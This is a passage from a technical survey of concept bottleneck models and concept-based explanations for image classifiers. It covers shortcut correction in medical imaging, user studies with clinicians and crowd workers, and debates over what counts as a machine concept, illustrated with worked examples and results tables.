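They call this the linearity problem and conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. To demonstrate it, they built bottlenecks for 100 ImageNet classes from terms in Roman law and from random strings such as "yeoxs". Both were more than 85% accurate.

"Redundant" is too strong as a general claim. The two layers can't reproduce every possible $W$ if there are fewer concepts than activations, or if each class may use only a few concepts. A user can also change a concept value and get a different label. But a list of thousands of concepts removes the first restriction, and 25 to 35 weights per class leave considerable freedom.

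Their solution is to compute the concepts with two layers and set negative values to zero between them. With this change, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings reduced accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to about 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Setting negative values to zero prevents the layers from merging into one, but the dimension count still applies to the scores themselves. If the new layers imitated enough random scores perfectly, a linear label predictor could still recover the embedding behind them.

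Tapli and colleagues also propose testing a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turn the scores into probabilities $p_j$ with the softmax function, and compute the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

A low value means a few concepts stand out. If all 100 are equally strong, $H$ is 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, the average was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. For comparison, 39 equally strong concepts would give an entropy of 3.66, and 90 would give 4.50.

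For birds, however, the human-made CUB attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, equivalent to 74 and 89 concepts. Either the vision-language model recognises the attributes poorly or the test is not sensitive enough for such detailed lists. The test also can't detect errors, because a concept that stands out in the wrong images lowers the entropy as much as one that stands out in the right images.

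The restriction lowers accuracy. On the ImageNet classes, the non-linear CBM reached 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same network. Also training the CBM to imitate that classifier's outputs raised its accuracy to 85.5%. With the best available image networks, the method reached 86.7% on CUB and 81.6% on the full ImageNet. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that the imitation might introduce leakage, but they did not test for it.

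### Are the concept scores right?

A bottleneck can base its predictions on its concepts and still detect those concepts incorrectly. One label-free CBM classified a photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet because its value for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that value to zero corrected the prediction. The filter that discards poorly learned units only checks whether they agree with CLIP, so it can't catch an error that CLIP also makes.

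Wang and Paschke found similar errors even when the prediction was correct. For a photograph of bowling, the active phrases included "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards. For the clean and jerk, a weightlifting move, the phrases included "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean". Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialized concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma.

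Even without CLIP, concepts read from a network that was never trained on them are less accurate than concepts predicted by a CBM trained on annotations. Koh and colleagues had found this for knee X-rays and bird photos.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues (2025) compared machine-made concept labels with expert annotations and found that the two can differ considerably, depending on the task. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend methods that use human labels where these exist, for example in medicine.

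Srivastava and colleagues proposed VLG-CBM in 2024 to make the labels more accurate by locating each concept in the image. According to Tapli and colleagues, an object detector that accepts text searches the training images for the concepts, and the regions it finds become the concept labels. A phrase about billiards should then label an image only if the detector finds a matching object in it. Tapli and colleagues point out that this approach can't cover concepts without a visible region, such as context or abstract relations.

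Srivastava and colleagues also introduced a measure of the average number of concepts a model uses per class, and argued that models should be compared with this number held equal. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke reported that a single bottleneck with ConceptNet phrases was still 85.9% accurate under a penalty strong enough to leave five concepts per class. Accuracy fell to about 37% for a bottleneck with 60 random phrases under a nearly identical penalty. Using fewer concepts per class makes an explanation easier to read and makes accuracy better evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task.

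## From 2021: medical models and the correction of shortcuts

Vision-language models are least reliable for specialized concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, but medicine has become a main application of concept-based methods. One reason is that doctors already reason with named findings, so researchers don't have to invent the concepts. For example, dermatologists look for this veil when deciding whether a mole is a melanoma, and radiologists grade arthritis by bone spurs.

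Another reason is that medical networks often learn shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some of the hospitals, so the markers predicted the diagnosis. Other networks predicted cancer from how a laboratory had stained the tissue. Such errors are easy to miss because the test images usually come from the same hospitals as the training images. Researchers call this reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to other signals.

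### Eight signs of skin cancer

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a post-hoc CBM that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. They used a network already trained on HAM10000, a collection of close-up photographs of skin, and took eight clinical concepts from a second collection. The CBM had a ROC AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. The CBM's largest weights agreed with medical knowledge. Irregular streaks and the blue-whitish veil counted towards "malignant", while regular streaks and typical pigment networks counted towards "benign".

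On the SIIM-ISIC collection, a bottleneck with the same eight concepts scored 0.736, and a classifier using all of the network's activations scored 0.821. That gap of 0.085 is large for a diagnostic tool, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the bottleneck as matching the original model on both collections. Adding a side channel raised the score to 0.801, though with a standard error of 0.056.

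Sensible weights also don't show that the model detects the signs correctly, and the CAVs that Nicolson and colleagues trained for similar signs were unreliable. The SkinCon experiments showed that correcting the concepts by hand can't fully make up for this.

According to Knab and colleagues, a 2026 survey by Mpinda and colleagues covers 17 CBMs with a focus on medical data.

### Finding the concept behind a mistake

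When a network misclassifies an image, a developer usually has to look through many similar errors and guess the cause. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) automated this by searching for the change in concepts that would correct the prediction. If a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, that change might be "more stripes".

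The method starts with a bank of CAVs. Abid and colleagues trained 170 and kept the 168 whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on new pictures. They scaled each CAV so that one unit of "redness" means the largest amount of redness in the examples. For a misclassified image $x$ with true label $y$, the method then looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(y,\ t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde{c}_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2$$

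Here $b(x)$ is the list of activations, $t$ is the rest of the network and $\tilde{c}_i$ is the scaled CAV for concept $i$. The first term is small when the changed activations lead to the right label, and the other two favour small changes to few concepts. To stay realistic, the search can't add a concept that the image already contains, remove one that is absent, or exceed the largest amount in the examples.

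Suppose a network's training images show dogs only in snow, and it computes its "dog" score as snout + 3 × snow, while "cat" has a fixed score of 2. A dog on grass with a snout value of 1 scores 1, so the network classifies it as a cat. Correcting this would take just over a third of a unit of snow, but more than a whole unit of snout. The method therefore gives "snow" a high positive score, which shows the developer that the network relies on snow.

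To test this, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal. In each network's training data, one animal always appeared with the same extra feature, such as snow. On misclassified pictures of that animal without the feature, the method ranked the feature among its top three concepts 95% of the time, compared with 91% for trying one concept at a time and 2% for random choice. On control networks trained without the shortcut, the method's rate fell to 4%, so it was not just selecting whatever the pictures lacked.

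They then examined a network that classifies skin photographs into 114 conditions with only 20% accuracy. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data included 259 images of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. In 23 of 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. The remedy is to collect more photographs of dark skin. For other errors, the method identified blur or body hair, and a dermatologist found these explanations plausible.

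In the last experiment, a network had learned to detect a collapsed lung from frontal chest X-rays taken at one institution. Abid and colleagues selected 150 side views from another hospital that the network had misclassified, and "lateral view" had the most negative score for all 150. This is limited evidence because every image was a side view and the concept bank included that concept. A control network trained on both views would have made the result more convincing.

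If the bank lacks the concept responsible, the method returns concepts that resemble it or often occur with it. For example, a developer who doesn't suspect snow might see "sled" and have to infer that snow is responsible.

### Removing a direction from a network

Once someone has identified a shortcut, they can try to stop the network from using it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. These methods compute a CAV for the shortcut from images with and without it, all from the same class. Otherwise, if most of the images with a hospital's marker showed cancer and most of those without it didn't, the CAV would mix the marker with the disease.

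The projective version, P-ClArC, adds a layer to the network that changes the activations $a$ to

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a - v \cdot z)\,v$$

where $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length one, and $z$ is the average of the activations for images without the shortcut. Afterwards every image has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v \cdot z = 1$, an image with activations (3, 2) has a value of 3.4 along $v$. The layer subtracts 2.4 times $v$, which leaves (1.56, 0.08), with a value of 1.

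The same step can remove medical evidence. Suppose a sign of cancer adds (0, 1) to the activations. Because this overlaps with $v$, the sign adds only (−0.48, 0.36) after the projection, which has a length of 0.6 instead of 1. The projection leaves the sign unchanged only if the sign is perpendicular to $v$. The projection also applies to every class, even if the concept is a shortcut for one disease and real evidence for another.

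*From Hope to Safety* (2023) avoids this by changing the training instead. Its method, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with an added penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a [m \cdot f(a)] \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $f(a)$ is the list of class scores, and $m$ holds one number per class. The expression inside the large brackets is essentially the sensitivity that TCAV measures, so training pushes the network's sensitivity to the shortcut towards zero. Setting a class's entry in $m$ to zero leaves that class out of the correction. If the CAV points in the wrong direction, both methods may leave the shortcut in place or suppress something useful.

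### Two hospitals with different stains

Delzer and Bender tested these methods on tissue slides from Camelyon17, some of which show breast cancer that has spread. They used slides from two hospitals, one with pinkish images and the other with more purple ones. In their training data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. Each of the two rare combinations had only eight training images.

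The network was 99% accurate on validation images with the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, its accuracy was 55.3%, not much better than guessing. Its accuracy on the worst combination, called the worst-group accuracy, was 9.2%. This metric measures how well a model performs on patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the second column, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, and only the cancer images were skewed. The third column gives results for a smaller dataset of ovarian follicles. Larger follicles are naturally more likely to be growing, but size is not a valid criterion.

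| Correction | Both classes skewed | Only cancer skewed | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 42.1 | 48.1 |
| P-ClArC | 62.6 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Retraining the last layer on equal groups | 23.0 | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Giving more weight to groups with high error | 53.9 | 75.6 | 66.7 |
| Adding counterfactual images | 45.9 | 36.2 | 66.7 |

With both classes skewed, the concept-based corrections worked best, and RR-ClArC raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 55.3% to 81.3%. With only the cancer images skewed, the average barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.1%, so accuracy rose for the worst group but fell for others. Giving more weight to groups with high error, which doesn't involve concepts, worked better in that case. On the follicles, the differences between the corrections mean little because the test set had only about 150 images.

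All the methods in the table except the last received the true hospital or follicle size for each training image. In practice, someone would have to supply these labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them automatically by clustering heat maps, which should separate images the network classified by colour from those it classified by tissue. They couldn't find usable clusters for the tissue slides with both classes skewed. They did find usable clusters for the follicles, but RR-ClArC then reduced average accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have found some of the clusters.

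The last method in the table, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need these labels. It changes an image until the network's prediction flips, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Across the study's nine datasets, some of them not medical, it most often had the highest average accuracy. But Bender helped develop the method, and in place of an expert the study used a second network trained on balanced data, which real users wouldn't have.

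The skin, X-ray and tissue experiments all used stored images. None tested a model prospectively, on new patients as they arrived, so the experiments don't show whether the corrections would improve diagnoses in a clinic.

### Deleting a concept from a bottleneck

In a post-hoc CBM, a user can sometimes remove a shortcut by setting a weight to zero. For example, if tables appeared only with dogs in the training pictures, the user can zero the weight that connects "dog" to the class "table". This edit changes the model for every input, whereas an intervention corrects one prediction.

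Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in ten such cases from MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs by the objects that appear together. Deletion alone leaves the edited class with less total weight than its rivals, so they also tried rescaling the remaining weights. Suppose "table" has weights of 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "legs". After deleting "dog", doubling the other two weights to 4 and 2 restores the total of 6.

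| Accuracy (%) | Before | After deletion | After deletion and rescaling | After retraining on the new kind of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid with a side channel | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Deletion with rescaling gave almost half the benefit of retraining and required no new pictures. The hybrid improved less, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute to its side channel, which can still carry information about the dog.

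In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers, who weren't told what the shortcut was, saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They deleted between three and four on average, in about 34 seconds. Their deletions raised accuracy on that class from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. The hybrid gained nearly as much from people's choices, from 64.2% to 73.6%, so a side channel doesn't always undo an edit.

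When *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) repeated the experiment, deleting the misleading concepts reduced a linear CBM's average accuracy over six MetaShift cases from about 85% to 78%. In one case, beds appeared with cats in the training pictures and with dogs in the test pictures. After "cat" was deleted, the model didn't recognise a single bed. It used about ten concepts per class, and those left for "bed" apparently provided too little evidence to outweigh the other classes. Rescaling can enlarge small weights, but it has no effect on useful concepts whose weights are zero.

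### Why the shortcut comes back

The remaining concepts can also encode a shortcut that a user has deleted. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) studied both problems in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. In their main dataset, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. If a user deletes the concepts "beach", "sea" and "lake", a concept that describes the bird may still respond to the background.

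Suppose CLIP's image embeddings had two numbers, one for a duck's shape and one for water, and the phrase "duck-like body" were at (0.8, 0.6). A picture of water without a duck, at (0, 1), would score 0.6 for "duck-like body". The experiments with random phrases also showed that enough scores determine the entire embedding, so if the concept list is long, a label predictor trained on the remaining concepts could still reconstruct the background.

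Retraining on the same biased photographs can therefore bring the shortcut back. Enouen and Galhotra deleted the background concepts and then retrained, after which "water" was among the five strongest concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" was among the five strongest for landbirds.

Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to make the training data less biased. It has three steps before retraining:

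1. It records the value of every deleted concept for every training image, for example how strongly each photograph shows a beach.
2. It gives each image a weight that breaks the connection between these values and the label. To find the weights, it makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled and trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of values and labels from real ones. If the classifier gives image $i$ a probability $\eta_i$ of coming from the shuffled copy, the weight is $u_i = \eta_i / (1 - \eta_i)$.
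3. It blends some images with pictures of a deleted concept while keeping their labels. It mostly chooses images with low weights, so a waterbird on water might get some bamboo in the background.

For example, a dataset might have 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds, 45 on land and 5 on water. After shuffling, each combination would have about 25 images. A waterbird on land then has $\eta$ = 25/(25 + 5) = 0.83 and a weight of 5, while a waterbird on water has $\eta$ = 25/(25 + 45) = 0.36 and a weight of 0.56. The 5 waterbirds on land now have the same total weight as the 45 on water, 25, and the background no longer predicts the label.

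Six people chose which concepts to delete from a post-hoc CBM and from PIP-Net, the prototype network. The table shows average worst-group accuracy in percent.

| | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Deletion only | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
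| CBDebug without blending | 55.6 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Deletion alone harmed the post-hoc CBM but slightly helped PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts and the post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30, so more concepts remain in PIP-Net after deletion. CBDebug improved on the original in all four cases, but its results for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points. Blending lowered the average in that case, so most of the benefit came from the weights.

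Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model choose the concepts to delete. On photographs of faces, where a typical label is hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the ROC AUC rose from 0.393, which is worse than guessing, to 0.580, which is only slightly better than guessing and far below what a doctor would need.

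### Shortcuts missing from the list

CBDebug can only balance the data for shortcuts that appear among the model's concepts. If a skin model's concepts are eight clinical signs and none describes the camera, a user cannot delete "camera". The value for "irregular streaks" might still depend partly on the camera, yet the explanation would look medically sound. Enouen and Galhotra make the related point that CBMs trained on annotated concepts can hide shortcuts among their other concepts. Models that find their own concepts are more likely to show a shortcut separately, where a user can notice it.

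Developers can reduce this risk by adding suspected shortcuts, such as rulers, scanner types and hospital markers, to the list. But they can't add shortcuts they don't suspect, and some, like the compression marks that misled ProtoPNet, are barely visible to people. Testing on images from other hospitals can reveal a problem even when nobody knows which shortcut is causing it.

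## From 2022: tests with people, and the limits of human concepts

In most experiments with concept bottlenecks, the corrections came from a dataset's annotations instead of a person. Such experiments can't show whether a concept-based explanation helps the doctor or engineer who reads it. People may like an explanation, or trust the model more because of it, without making better decisions.

### Believing explanations of wrong answers

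In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On bird photographs, they compared two kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four different species and had to pick the right species. The researchers hid the species' names so that participants had to use the explanations.

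| Explanation | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right choice among four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. Because nobody judged predictions without an explanation, some of this may reflect a general tendency to answer "correct". The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, where guessing would give 25%. On photographs that it misclassified, people using heat maps chose the right species 26.4% and 32.0% of the time. The researchers did not run the test with misclassified photographs for the prototype networks.

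They also asked people how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the network's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation was not significant either, but the reported p-values imply only about ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Critics object to how the studies presented the prototypes. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions per photograph, and participants made only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that participants in HIVE did not see ProtoPNet's similarity scores and saw its prototypes sorted by class, which is not how the network uses them. But pilot participants had found the full tree of 511 decision points overwhelming, so a faithful display might have made the results worse.

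Participants still liked having explanations. To switch to a model without them, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Predicting what a model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a stricter test, in which a person understands a model if they can predict its output on new images. Participants studied 15 images in three rounds, with the model's answers and, in most groups, a heat map. After each round they predicted the model's answers for seven new images without any explanation. The usefulness of an explanation after $K$ training images is

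$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is that of a person who trained on the same images without them. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so a person who knows wolves well gains nothing from that knowledge when the model is wrong.

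The analysis covered 723 people and three tasks. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and people who had seen Grad-CAM heat maps correctly predicted its answers 82% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. The best heat maps improved predictions by 13% in the task with two families of leaves, but no heat map helped in the task with two kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that the highlighted parts of the two foxes look alike, so a person also needs to know what the model detects there.

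Named concepts are supposed to provide that missing information, but Colin and colleagues also cite an experiment on artificial images in which concept-based explanations were no better than no explanation at helping people find the features a model relied on.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They showed 125 people photographs of scenes and asked which concepts from a list were present. A formula then turned each person's answers into scores for four possible classes. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead.

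| | Concepts recognized (%) | Model's answer predicted (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example images | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

The researchers used only images whose true concepts gave the model's answer, so someone who recognized every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The errors came from people misjudging what was in the picture. The lead over example images is also too small to mean much with about 30 people per group.

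When asked how many concepts they wanted, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but their results suggest a lower limit, since people missed 43% of the concepts present when the list had 32. The original bird CBM has 112 concepts, and the label-free CBM for ImageNet has 4,505.

### Dermatologists and their second opinion

Doctors should find medical concepts easier to judge than these participants found household objects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) built a network that detects features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It works like a CBM with a fixed rule as its label predictor. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images to train it. The network's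 balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

The researchers then recruited 116 clinicians to diagnose images in three phases: without help, with the network's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus an explanation showing which features the network had found and where. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the network by 18%, compared with the network's diagnosis alone. But their balanced accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, which was not statistically significant. The phase with explanations always came last and used images the clinicians had already diagnosed with the network's help, so familiarity may account for some of the added confidence.

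More trust is useful only when the network is right. Clinicians agreed with the network's wrong diagnoses 67.9% of the time with explanations, up from 63.0% without them. This increase was not significant either, but there was no sign that the explanations helped clinicians notice errors. Clinicians with more experience examining skin under magnification benefited slightly more from the explanations.

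A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant improvement. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and explanations raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a standard AI system, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images.

None of these doctors could correct the network's concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 dermatology clinicians a CBM whose concept values they could change with sliders. The seven who did so diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't. The changes usually made the concept values more accurate, but only 14 of 93 changed the model's diagnosis, and the model's accuracy mostly did not improve. In the simulations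 by Koh and colleagues, correcting concepts had greatly reduced errors. However, the study could have missed a real benefit because it had only 12 clinicians and ten images each.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a CBM. They made better choices when they saw the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, than when they saw only the recommended move. Changing the concepts brought no further significant improvement.

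### Corrections by hundreds of people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of CBMs so far. The analysis covered 363 people who sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 who tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items alone, with the model's label, with the label and six concepts, or with concepts they could change. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

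The table shows people's accuracy in percent, with the results from the dermatologists for comparison.

| Study | Alone | With the model's label | With label and concepts | With concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, skin | 66.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | – |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Bogani and colleagues, sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the label. Adding the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either of Bogani and colleagues' studies, but it did help with emails the model had misclassified. People who saw the concepts classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

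About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Among those who did in the sparrow task, accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone. Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and users interact with them. But the participants who changed concepts may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers reply that excluding inactive participants made no difference in the email task. This only partly answers the objection, because careful people may have an advantage only when they can check the concepts against a picture.

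Emails may have been harder because people corrected fewer of the wrong concepts and changed more of the right ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. If one of a bird's six concepts is wrong, that means 0.33 repairs and 0.25 new mistakes per picture on average. For emails, the rates were 22% and 9%, and the same calculation gives 0.22 repairs and 0.45 new mistakes. People probably made some of these changes to see how the label would change. Others may reflect honest disagreement, since "operational tone" is much more open to interpretation than "striped chest".

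Unlike the dermatologists, these participants did not trust the model more when they saw its concepts. Those who changed concepts rated it lower on one question, whether it could do better than a human novice. Bogani and colleagues suspect that seeing the model's mistakes reduced their trust. If so, lower trust could be a benefit, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

Evidence from hospitals is limited but more favourable. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants across six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately when they used interactive concepts. Two studies of heat maps on prostate scans, with ten radiologists each, reported no benefit.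 The studies had different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Chess concepts without names

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained to use dermatologists' features may miss patterns that people have never noticed. Every method that starts from a list of human concepts has this limit. Chess is a good place to look for such patterns, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

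In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that seem to go beyond human chess knowledge. They taught each concept using prototypes, which here are chess positions that illustrate the concept, not stored image patches as in ProtoPNet. Four top grandmasters studied these prototypes, and all four became better at solving such positions.

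Grandmasters already know the established ideas of chess, so they probably didn't improve by learning one of those. However, four players are too few to estimate how well other people would learn. Finding better solutions also doesn't prove that a player has learned AlphaZero's concept, because a different idea can lead to the same move. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people can't learn a concept that has no name.

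### Shared meaning or successful prediction

Researchers disagree about whether something in a network has to match a human idea to count as a concept. Marconato and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), hold that people can understand a representation only as far as it fits the concepts they already have. Their mathematical framework includes a human observer and defines alignment between the machine's representation and that person's vocabulary. They explain alignment through a "name transfer game" about whether the person's names for concepts also apply to the machine's variables.

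Suppose pictures differ only in size $s$ and brightness $b$, and a network stores $s + b$ and $s - b$. It has lost no information, since their sum is $2s$ and their difference is $2b$. But if a person names the first number "size", brightening a picture will seem to enlarge the object, because that number mixes two concepts. Separating the concepts, which is called disentanglement, would solve this problem, though a network could also separate its variables in a way that matches no human concept.

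The alternative is to accept any direction in the activations that helps predict what the network does. This standard suits AlphaZero, whose most interesting concepts may have no human counterpart. But it is too permissive on its own. Wang and Paschke's bottlenecks of random phrases, such as "river bright stone", classified images accurately, but nobody could use those phrases to check or correct a prediction. Colin and colleagues' test avoids this problem by requiring that a person, not just an algorithm, can predict what the network does.

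The right standard therefore depends on how the concepts are used. When a radiologist corrects a network's prediction of "bone spur", the network's concept must match the radiologist's. A chess player who wants to learn from AlphaZero only needs to recognize when an idea applies and what to do then.

Shared meaning is also harder to pin down than it sounds. Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different clinicians chose to justify a diagnosis of the same image, using

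$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of features. If one doctor lists three features, another lists two, and they share one, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average between clinicians was 0.28, and between clinicians and the network it was 0.27. By this measure, the network agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. But two doctors may see the same features and mention different ones, so a low overlap doesn't prove that they understand the terms differently.

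### Fuzzy edges and straight boundaries

Many human concepts have no sharp boundary. Whether a direction in a network can still represent them depends on what a concept is. In the oldest theory, a concept is a definition, such as "a shape with three straight sides" for a triangle. In prototype theory, from psychology, people judge a case by its similarity to a typical example. In exemplar theory, they compare it with many remembered examples.

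A direction can represent one version of prototype theory exactly. Let $p$ be the average activations for striped pictures and $q$ the average for plain ones. A picture with activations $a$ is more striped the closer it is to $p$ compared with $q$:

$$\lVert a - q \rVert^2 - \lVert a - p \rVert^2 = 2(p - q) \cdot a + \lVert q \rVert^2 - \lVert p \rVert^2$$

The squared length of $a$ cancels, leaving a linear score along $p - q$. This is the same direction as Pahde and colleagues' pattern-based CAV. The score changes gradually, so borderline cases score near zero. With $p = (2, 0)$ and $q = (0, 0)$, a typical striped picture scores 4 and one halfway between the two averages scores 0.

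So a direction can represent a concept with fuzzy edges. But a linear score keeps rising past the typical case, so a picture at (10, 0) would score 36 even though it is far from any typical striped picture. A direction also fails when the examples form separate groups with other things between them, as exemplar theory allows. For example, Crabbé and van der Schaar placed tigers and zebras in opposite corners, which requires a region instead of a direction.

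Fuzzy concepts cause a different problem for someone correcting a CBM. A value of 0.7 for "striped" could mean that the bird is fairly striped or that the model is 70% sure it has stripes. Bogani and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Blackjack experiment, whose sliders let players enter intermediate values for facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

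### New words for machine concepts

If networks have useful concepts that people lack, people need a way to talk about them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), propose inventing new words. They accept that people may be able to describe any concept in existing language by combining familiar ideas, but argue that such a description could be long, cumbersome and hard to combine with other words.

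Chess already has words of this kind. "Zugzwang" means that a player would be fine if they could pass, but has to move, and any move will make their position worse. Anyone can follow that description, but the word lets players say "playing for zugzwang" or "one move from zugzwang" without repeating the description. The disagreement is therefore more about whether people could think and talk about machine concepts efficiently than about whether they could understand them.

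A new word is useful only if people and the network apply it to the same cases. This could be tested by having people learn the word from examples, then predict when the network's concept will be active in new ones. The concept must also be stable enough to be worth naming. That is doubtful for most of the sparse autoencoder directions that Paulo and Belrose studied, since they did not recur with a different random seed.

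## From 2023: language models with concept layers

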